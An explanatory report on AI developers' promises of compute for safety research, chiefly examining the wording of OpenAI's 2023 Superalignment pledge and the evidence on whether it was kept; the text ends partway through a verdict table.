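# Compute set aside for safety research: AI developers' promises and how to check them

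## Why compute is used as a budget for safety research

Compute is the work that AI chips do. Leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need enormous amounts of it to train their models, run them for customers and carry out research experiments. These experiments include capabilities research, which improves what models can do, and safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended or to detect when they do not. Both kinds of research use the same chips, so a developer can treat compute as a budget and promise part of it to safety. The safety share is that part divided by a stated total, called the base.

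The debate centres on three figures. In July 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promised safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. In 2023 and 2024 a group of academics called on developers to put at least one third of their AI research spending into safety. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the compute held on one date, the second a share of research spending, and the third a share of the research compute used over a week.

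### Chips, GPU-hours and H100-equivalents

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia is the main supplier, though Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium. The usual unit for a compute budget is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip running for one hour. A team that keeps 1,000 chips busy for a week uses 168,000 GPU-hours.

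GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of compute because chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the conversion as a chip's theoretical maximum number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 about 2.5.

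The choice of unit can change a promise considerably. If a developer gives its safety team a fifth of all GPU-hours, but on H100s, and runs everything else on GB200s, the team gets only about 9 percent of the compute. Even H100-equivalents measure peak speed on a specification sheet, and the useful work a chip does also depends on the program and how well engineers have tuned it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers had available at the end of 2025.

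| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These are outside estimates of varying quality. The estimate for OpenAI is among the better ones because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), so Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips from that power and Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a figure that OpenAI, a competitor, put in a memo to its investors. The ranges are wide enough to affect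 any outside estimate of a safety share. If OpenAI's safety researchers had 100,000 H100-equivalents, a hypothetical number, their share would be 8 percent at the low end of the range and under 5 percent at the high end.

The totals also grow very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that, a roughly seventeenfold increase in two years. A promise of a fixed number of chips may therefore equal a promise of a percentage of compute when a company makes it, but amount to far less a year later.

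### Where the compute goes

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job on their chips and sort the GPU-hours by use. Their categories are a convenient map of what happens inside a developer:

- Customer inference: running finished models to answer outside users, through a chat page, an app or a programming interface.
- Safeguard classifiers: smaller models that watch this traffic for misuse.
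- Internal inference: running models for the company's own purposes. Staff use them as coding agents and test them in evaluations, and models in training make practice attempts at tasks, from which they learn.
- Research and development: experiments on algorithms and data, and the training of new models. Dean and Larsen divide this into work that improves capabilities and work that barely does.
- Idle capacity: spare machines that stand ready in case others fail, downtime, and new racks that have not yet started work.

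A hypothetical example of a published breakdown assigns 64 percent of compute to capabilities research, 19 percent to customers and 4 percent to other research. The best public evidence for a real company is less detailed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, with a larger share going to R&D in 2024. At a developer with an even split, 20 percent of R&D compute is 10 percent of all compute.

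According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produced its models, and other developers show the same pattern. A safety team that wants more chips therefore competes with a large number of other experiments, many of them small, as well as with the next flagship model.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move that capacity to research. Counting or excluding this capacity can change the estimate of a developer's total compute by around 10 to 25 percent. It is a poor basis for a promise because the developer would be pledging a share of compute it may not control.

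### How a research team gets compute

When an AI developer is part of a larger company, the parent company first divides compute among its businesses, at a level far above any research team. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used about 46 percent of the total (35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half), with a plausible range from a third to two thirds. At Meta, the AI lab competes for compute with the system that picks advertisements and posts for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch AI puts the lab's share at around half, but says the figure is rough.

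OpenAI and Anthropic don't have a large advertising company as a parent, but they rent nearly all their chips, so how much compute they have depends on contracts their leaders have signed, often for years ahead.

Much less is visible about how a lab divides compute among its teams, and practice surely differs between companies. Broadly, the leadership gives each team a compute budget for a period, such as a quarter. The team runs its jobs on a shared cluster, where scheduling software sets the order. When a project needs more compute than planned, the team asks for more before the next budget, and a manager or committee weighs the request against those from other teams.

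Safety research starts with some disadvantages in those contests. Customers who wait for an answer may leave, and the revenue from serving them is visible the same day. A large training run ties up thousands of connected chips for weeks, and interrupting it wastes work already done. A safety experiment can usually be put off for a week without anyone outside the team noticing, and then put off again for the same reason. This can happen even if nobody is hostile to safety, so a team that depends on ad hoc requests is in a weak position. One way to avoid competing for compute every week is for the leadership to promise the team a share in advance.

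Developers also use compute to recruit researchers. When Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta's new lab in 2025, he promised it "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Researchers choose employers partly by what experiments they will be able to run, so developers have a reason to promise compute to safety researchers too.

### Why promise compute and not money or staff

The simplest reason is that compute is scarce. Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* describes tight supply and a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices since the start of the year. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Also in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month for one whole data centre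 and part of another. When compute is this scarce, a developer that allocates chips to safety researchers gives up something it badly wants for other purposes, so outsiders can take its promise more seriously.

Getting chips also takes time, even with money available. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between about six weeks and six months to go from sale to operation, and cloud contracts commonly run for years. A safety team with a generous grant could rent a modest number of chips on the open market, but getting a large cluster at short notice would be much harder. Running the company's unreleased models on rented chips would be harder still, because developers guard those models closely.

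A promise of money also doesn't specify what the money will buy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about $19 billion in research and development expenses in 2025, including about $8 billion for compute. A developer could spend a large safety budget on salaries without setting aside any compute for safety research. A promise to hire staff has the same problem, because a company can hire fifty researchers and still leave them waiting for compute.

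Compute also has the advantage of being countable. Anthropic began publishing figures on its own compute allocation in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are physical objects in known buildings, and a cluster's software can record which job ran on which chip and for how long. But even if a log shows that a job took 10,000 GPU-hours, someone still has to judge whether the job was safety research, and Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot give a crisp definition of capabilities work.

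Finally, compute is a rival good, meaning that one person's use of it excludes another's. A chip that is training an experimental model for the safety team cannot be used to serve customers at the same time. By contrast, a company can promise to pay attention to safety, or declare it the highest priority, without taking anything away from its products. The results of safety research are not rival in the same way as the compute. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be good safety research and also improve the product, an effect called capability spillover.

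More recently, compute has begun to stand in for labour. According to Soni, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. When a research team can use its GPU-hours to run agents that write code and carry out experiments, its compute budget partly determines how much labour it has.

### What a compute figure leaves out

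Compute is far from a complete substitute for researchers. People still choose the questions and decide whether to believe the answers, and without enough researchers to direct them, chips will sit idle or run experiments of little value. A developer can therefore technically keep a compute promise by offering a small team capacity it cannot use. It would help if the promise specified whether it covers compute offered or compute used.

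A low share of compute does not prove that a developer neglects safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic itself warns that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure the company's overall effort. Reading through records of a model's behaviour or designing a test for deception takes skilled people and perhaps a few chips, and a year of such work can use less compute than one careless training experiment.

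The figure also doesn't show when the chips are available. Chips that arrive after a model's release don't help the people who had to test it beforehand. For most researchers, a reserved block of connected chips is more useful than the same number of GPU-hours split into short overnight slots, where any job may be interrupted.

Safety research also depends on access to the best models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, and a team with plenty of compute could miss it if allowed to study only last year's model. A compute promise is therefore more informative when the company also states how many researchers will use the chips and which models they may study.

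### A share is not a cap

Several proposals use compute budgets for a different purpose, to slow AI development. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for internal research and development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) mentions requiring companies to use all their compute for inference as one way to enforce a temporary pause on capabilities.

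A developer can keep a promise to give safety a fixed share of its compute without limiting the growth of its other work. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute gives 20 to safety. If its fleet quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's recently did, it can keep its promise by giving safety 80 units while everything else grows from 80 units to 320. A cap would stop that growth, but a developer could obey it without giving any compute to safety. In Dean and Larsen's illustration of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, and customers become the largest users, with 51 percent.

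This report covers the first instrument, a share of compute set aside for safety research. It discusses caps only where the methods for checking them would also work for checking a share.

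## What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who wrote it, thought superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could arrive within the decade. Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only while people can recognise a good answer. Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail for systems far smarter than the people rating them, and wrote that OpenAI had no other way to control such a system.

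OpenAI therefore started a new team, Superalignment, led by the two authors. Sutskever was a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist, and Leike was its head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intent. They gave themselves four years to solve the "core technical challenges" of aligning superintelligence, but did not guarantee success. They said that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human and then run it on a very large scale, which is why the project needed so much compute.

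### The wording

OpenAI states the compute commitment twice in the announcement. In the summary at the top, it says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it adds "over the next four years" after "to date" and describes the effort as solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI calls the new team its main bet in basic research, but also expects many other teams to contribute, with work ranging from new methods to deployment.

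The announcement gives no figure in chips, GPU-hours or dollars, so an outsider could not work out how much compute 20 percent was. Leike described the commitment's size only by comparison, calling it on Twitter the largest investment in alignment ever made and "probably more than humanity has spent on alignment research in total so far", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

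Jan Leike explained the choice of 20 percent in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month. He said the number had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that if it had been much larger, people might have doubted that OpenAI could honour it and still train leading models. The amount of compute the research would need was a separate question, and Leike said nobody really knew the answer.

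The wording leaves four things open: the base, the timetable, the recipient and the work that qualifies.

### Which compute is the base?

"Secured to date" most naturally describes an amount fixed in July 2023. On that reading, OpenAI did not promise a fifth of whatever compute it would hold in 2025 or 2027. Leike's answers support that reading. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it obtained more compute, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said the team might need much less than it had been promised, or might need more and "have to go back and ask".

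In August 2023, Rob Wiblin interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast and passed on a sceptical listener's question about whether the pledge would end up small next to OpenAI's future compute. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it increased by much more than a factor of three, rather than with spending on capabilities. He was also confident that a good research plan would get the team more compute later. That may have been a fair expectation, but it meant that any growth in the safety budget would again depend on the ordinary competition for chips.

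The word "secured" is less clear, because it could describe chips a company already runs or chips it has contracted to receive next year. Leike told both interviewers that the figure covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had ordered. This is the best evidence on the point, though it doesn't come from the announcement. Because OpenAI rented its chips, the orders were presumably contracts for future capacity, and Leike did not say how far ahead they ran.

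Contracted capacity can be very different from working capacity. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since said it reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of US capacity years ahead of schedule, although it had contracted 3 of those gigawatts within the previous 90 days.

"Over the next four years" could also modify "secured". The base would then be all the compute that OpenAI had already arranged to receive up to 2027. Reuters worded its report this way, writing that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute "it has secured over the next four years" (printed in the South China Morning Post as *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'*). This reading is less likely because the summary at the top of the announcement omits the phrase, but the sentence in the body allows it.

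### What is the timetable?

The four years end in July 2027, and Leike also gave Filan "mid-2027" as the date for the research goal. As of October 2026, about nine months remain. The announcement doesn't include a schedule for using the compute over the four years. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never learned which of several schedules applied. The pledge could mean 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

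The promise could mean 20 percent a year or 5 percent a year, depending on what "compute" means. If it means chips, safety research gets a fifth of them for all four years. If it means a finite amount of work, such as everything the company's chips can do in one year, the company can provide a fifth of that work in four yearly instalments of 5 percent. The first reading seems more natural because nothing in the announcement limits the total to one year's work, but OpenAI didn't define the term.

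OpenAI could have planned in good faith to use little compute in 2023 and a great deal in 2027. In the timeline that Leike gave Filan, the team would know by mid-2025 which techniques to use and would have mostly finished its automated researcher by mid-2026, leaving the last year to run it at scale. He also said that the team still had a lot to learn about using so much compute wisely. Outsiders cannot tell such a plan apart from a broken promise until the four years are nearly over. Insiders told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, but OpenAI could still have answered that it planned to provide most of the compute near the end.

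### Who receives it?

In the summary, "this effort" could refer to the new team or to the whole attempt to align superintelligence. The body of the announcement suggests that the compute was for the problem rather than the team, and Leike described it the same way. He began to tell Filan that the compute would go "to this effort", then corrected himself with "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He told Wiblin more explicitly that it was "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment researchers might develop a method, and another team with more experience of large training runs might then scale it up and use most of the compute.

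The team's size makes this plausible. Leike told Filan that it had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. OpenAI had roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents by then, and a fifth of them would have come to nearly 700 for each of the 30 people. That is a lot for researchers who were still working out which experiments to run.

OpenAI promised compute for work on a problem, so compute that other teams spent on that problem would count toward the promise, along with the Superalignment team's own budget. For the same reason, the promise did not lapse when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

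### Which work qualifies?

OpenAI planned to use AI systems to help people judge the work of other AI systems, and to study how models trained on tasks that people can check behave on tasks that they can't. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside a model, and would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. OpenAI expected its priorities to change and expected to add new research areas.

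They also separated the new team's work from OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on misuse, bias, disinformation and other risks. The new team's work was "in addition to" this. Leike told Filan that the old alignment team had consisted of two groups. One worked on aligning OpenAI's best existing models, and its work had moved to other teams and grown into a project of probably more than a hundred people. The other studied problems that did not exist yet, and it became Superalignment. The natural reading is therefore that OpenAI could not count ChatGPT's safety training towards the 20 percent.

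It is still hard to say which compute counts toward the 20 percent. Leike hoped that the team's methods would help to align GPT-5, then a future product. If OpenAI used such a method to train a commercial model, the compute for that training could be counted on a generous reading, because the announcement mentions scaling methods up "to deployment". Leike also expected part of the automated researcher's work to be the same machine learning engineering that makes models more capable, and the announcement doesn't say whether the compute for training the underlying model would come out of the 20 percent. A company could reach almost any share by choosing how to classify a few large training runs.

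### A worked example

The choice of base and timetable matters most when compute grows quickly. As an illustration, not an estimate of OpenAI's compute, suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity in the first year and triples it every year. One unit running for a year provides one unit-year of compute, so over four years the developer has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 unit-years. The table shows how much safety research would receive under five readings of a 20 percent pledge.

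| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, every year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of original capacity plus 200 units on order for year 2 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 200 | 5% |
| 20% of original capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of original capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
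| 1% of original capacity for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |

Safety research gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Even a developer that sets aside a fifth of its original chips and never takes them back gives safety 2 percent of its compute over the period. The share starts at 20 percent and falls to 6.7 percent in the second year, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Counting chips on order raises safety's total from 80 to 200 unit-years, so Leike's remark about purchase orders could matter a good deal, depending on how much OpenAI had ordered.

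A growing developer can also make its promise easier to keep by waiting. In the last row, the developer leaves almost everything to the fourth year, when 17 units are only 0.6 percent of its capacity. Giving up the same 17 units in the first year would have been much harder.

### Did OpenAI's compute really triple?

OpenAI's own figures fit the example well. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company's finance chief, Friar (2026), put its computing capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and described this as a tripling every year. The 2023 figure is so small that rounding matters. Epoch AI allows for an error of up to 0.05 gigawatts either way, so capacity in 2024 could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 times the 2023 level. Epoch AI also treats the figures as year-end values and thinks they probably leave out the chips Microsoft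 uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers.

Capacity measured in H100-equivalents grew faster, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt. If capacity in the example quadruples each year instead of tripling, the four-year total is 8,500 unit-years, and a fifth of the original chips provides less than 1 percent of that total.

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is 40 megawatts, or about 2 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. As a share of computing power, it would be little more than 1 percent. These percentages are rough because OpenAI did not publish a figure for July 2023. The capacity in use then was presumably smaller, but outstanding orders may have increased the total to which the fifth applied. The published figures also cover only two of the three triplings in the example,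 so growth in the final year is an assumption.

### How the press shortened the promise

Some reports made clear that the 20% applied to compute OpenAI had already secured. The Decoder wrote of "20% of today's secured computing power", and AIwire kept the words "to date", although it wrongly described the safety of current models as part of the new team's work. Other reports left out this limit. The South China Morning Post described the project in a headline as using up "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power". In a July 2023 opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, Shapira also changed the recipient, writing that 20 percent of OpenAI's compute resources would go to the Superalignment team. Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project "over 20%" of its computational resources, though he read out the original sentence a few minutes later.

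The wording varied again when the promise returned to the news in May 2024. Fortune (2024) referred to 20 percent of OpenAI's "existing" computing resources, which is close to the original, but by then "existing" could mean at the time of the promise or at the time of the article. Six days later, Kahn's article in the same magazine used "20% of its computing power" in the headline and "then-available" resources in the first paragraph.

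In July 2023 the headline version did little harm, because the two amounts were still nearly the same. In the worked example, the headline version comes to 800 unit-years and the fixed-base version to 80, so someone who holds OpenAI to the headline is asking for ten times what the most natural reading of the announcement requires. Critics have a stronger case that the company broke its word if they use the smaller number.

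### What a clear pledge would state

Most of these problems would have been easy to avoid. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to judge its promise should state:

- The base: which chips it includes, on what date, and whether it counts capacity that is on order or that cloud partners control.
- The amount in a standard unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that the percentage has a known size.
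- Whether the amount stays fixed or grows with the company's compute.
- The start and end dates, with a minimum for each quarter or year.
- Who may spend the compute, and what happens to it if the company reorganises or closes that team.
- Which work counts, with a ruling on the difficult cases: safety training of commercial products, and the training of models that do safety research.
- Whether the promise covers compute offered or compute used, and whether unused compute carries over.
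- Who will report the figures, and how often.

A hypothetical pledge might read: "From 1 July 2023 to 30 June 2027, we will give research on aligning superintelligent AI at least 20 percent of the compute on all chips we own or rent. We will measure this in H100-equivalent hours and publish the figure every quarter. Chips count from the day they begin work. Training models for sale does not count as alignment research. Any team may apply for the compute, and unused compute carries over to the next quarter." A company that found this too expensive could replace "all chips we own or rent" with a fixed number of H100-equivalents. That promise would be much smaller after four years, but everyone would know that from the start.

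## Whether OpenAI kept the promise

The evidence is mostly what employees told journalists, plus a few short statements from the company. It strongly suggests that the Superalignment team received only a small part of the promised compute during the ten months it existed. Judging whether OpenAI broke the promise as written is harder, because the promise's four years run until July 2027 and other teams could also use the compute.

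### How the team got its chips

Kahn published the most detailed account on 21 May 2024, a few days after both of the team's leaders left. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never allocated the promised compute. The team drew on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and got far less than a fifth.

Between budget meetings, OpenAI researchers could request extra chips, known internally as "flex" compute, for new projects. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. By this account, Superalignment still had to compete for chips, which a promised share is supposed to prevent.

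In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

These sources were all anonymous and told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned). At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company in public. Altman said OpenAI had never used this clause and was fixing it. Given the clause, the sources' anonymity is little reason to doubt them.

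A better reason for caution is that people close to a team that has just lost a fight over resources may give a one-sided account of it. But they gave details that OpenAI could easily have denied if wrong, such as which executives turned down the requests. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. TechCrunch also reported that the compute never arrived, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. This adds little, since TechCrunch and Kahn may have spoken to the same people.

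The sources are good evidence about the Superalignment team's own compute budget, but much weaker evidence about the compute other teams used for aligning superintelligence, which would also count towards the promise.

### What Leike said under his own name

In July 2023 Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 percent was "not a small amount" and that he was impressed OpenAI was willing to allocate so much, as AIwire reported. On 17 May 2024, after resigning, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, and the research was getting harder to do.

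Leike's statement deserves more weight than any single anonymous account. He had helped to write the promise, he led the team, and he criticised the company in public when its exit agreements discouraged that. But in the posts that Kahn quotes, Leike doesn't mention the 20 percent or accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise. A team with a large allocation can also struggle for compute if its plans require even more. His posts show that the team was short of compute and that its research suffered, but the evidence for the size of the shortfall comes from other people's accounts.

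### When the trouble began

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and delivered the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after this. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation.

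One source disputed this version and said the team had these problems from the start. Both accounts could be true, since a shortage can exist from the beginning and then get worse, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage began in November, it could have resulted mostly from the quarrel between Altman and Sutskever. If it began in July, OpenAI failed to budget for the compute it had promised even while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was leading the team and sitting on the board.

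The other sources partly support the dissenting one. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent, a claim that covers the four months before the board crisis. OpenAI could reply that a new team of about 20 people did not yet need so many chips. That would explain a small budget, but not why the company kept refusing requests for more.

### How much compute the team received

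Kahn doesn't give a percentage for what the team got, but The New Yorker did in April 2026, in an investigation that drew on internal OpenAI documents. According to Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team received around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

One to two percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, as estimated by Epoch AI, was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 to 80 for each of the 25 or so people on the team when it closed. That would be generous for a university group, but it is a small fraction of the promised fifth.

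Tech Brew doesn't specify what the 1 to 2 percent is a share of. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute in early 2024, it would be a larger share of the smaller amount OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but still less than the promised 20 percent. Even if OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in those ten months, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimates suggest, 2 percent of the new total would be 8 percent of the old one.

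The true share could be smaller if the team used old hardware. If the figure counts chips, and each of the team's chips did a third as much work as each of the others, 1 to 2 percent of the chips provided only about 0.3 to 0.7 percent of the compute.

The figure is useful because "nothing close to 20 percent" could mean 10 percent or 1 percent. But it is second-hand, and Tech Brew doesn't connect it to a specific document, so it may come from a record or from somebody's memory. It may also not be independent of the 2024 reporting. One of Kahn's sources had mentioned "1% or 2%" as a possible level for the early years of the pledge, and the same people may have spoken to both publications.

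Tech Brew's article includes no response from OpenAI to the figure, only remarks about safety work in general. Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar disaster, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." This offhand remark is weak evidence of how OpenAI spends its compute.

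### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's first public response to Leike did not address the 20 percent. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and described how they saw future safety work. Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was then developing and away from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. The shift mattered because OpenAI had made the promise for the sake of those more powerful models.

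Two months later, Brian Schatz and four other US senators put twelve questions to Altman in a letter dated 22 July 2024 (US Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They also asked what steps the company was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

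Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported his answer as a promise to keep allocating 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's own wording was narrower. He wrote that OpenAI had committed "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and "not just" one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. In his answer on the pledge, he gave no figure for the compute used so far and listed no steps.

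Altman made the same point on social media the next day, in a post that NDTV reproduced. The promise had now appeared in three versions:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | At least 20% | At least 20% |
| Base | Compute secured "to date" | Compute "we had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Period | Four years | "Multi-year" | Not stated |
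| Purpose | Aligning superintelligence | AI safety | Safety efforts across the company |

Some critics accused OpenAI of denying that it had ever promised compute to the Superalignment team. OpenAI's position is stronger here, because in 2023 it promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to one team. Many people thought the promise was to the team, and OpenAI apparently did little to correct them while the team existed.

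OpenAI's claim about the purpose is much harder to defend. OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it distinguished in the announcement from work on ChatGPT's safety, misuse and bias. The new wording, "AI safety", can include all of those, so OpenAI can count compute that it was probably going to use anyway, which would make the promise much easier to keep.

Changing four years from July 2023 to a "multi-year period" matters too, because it removes the deadline. Altman's version is also less specific about which compute the share comes from, which makes the promise larger. Anyone who reads his post without knowing the original would think that OpenAI gives safety a fifth of all its compute. Kwon kept the limit to compute OpenAI already had, but only through the word "had". The senators had asked about a share of OpenAI's computing resources in general, so a reader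 could easily take his reply as a plain yes.

### What happened to the work after May 2024

OpenAI pledged the compute to work on a problem, so it could still have kept the promise by giving the compute to other teams working on that problem. The company told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it would reassign them, and Fortune (2024) reported that they joined OpenAI's broader research efforts.

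Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 employees had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. AGI roughly means AI as capable as a person. He said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. This is one former employee's count, and the group was not the same as the Superalignment team. It suggests that research on the problem continued with fewer people, but doesn't show how much compute they had.

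OpenAI has written about alignment research several times since then. In February 2026, it gave $7.5 million to a fund for independent researchers. The announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, said that developers like OpenAI were well placed to do alignment research that needs "significant compute", and that OpenAI invested heavily in such work. That September, *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), described the company's alignment methods at length and called for extreme caution. Neither text mentions the 2023 promise or states what share of compute goes to alignment.

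In 2026, OpenAI gave a different 20 percent figure that is easy to confuse with the pledge. It estimated that monitoring its most capable models during training, evaluation and other use with tools took extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference were a quarter of OpenAI's compute, for example, the monitoring would use the equivalent of 5 percent of the total.

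This monitoring would not obviously count as solving superintelligence alignment, but it could easily count as a safety effort across the company. Kwon's wording might therefore let OpenAI count a large amount of compute that it needs just to operate its models safely.

The safety teams also came up in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. Piedmont Exedra reports that, under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed a lot of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These remarks were not about the promised 20 percent.

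According to the same report, Campbell said she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to disband Superalignment. The articles from May 2024 are probably more reliable on the date, because journalists wrote them within days of the event. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the dismissal doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise about compute.

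### The verdict under each reading

The table applies this evidence to the main readings of the promise. In every row except the last, the promised share is a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Superalignment team gets 20% from the start | Broken by May 2024 |
| All work on aligning superintelligence gets 20% every year | Very probably broken in the first year |
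| All work on aligning superintelligence gets 5% every year | Probably broken in the first year |
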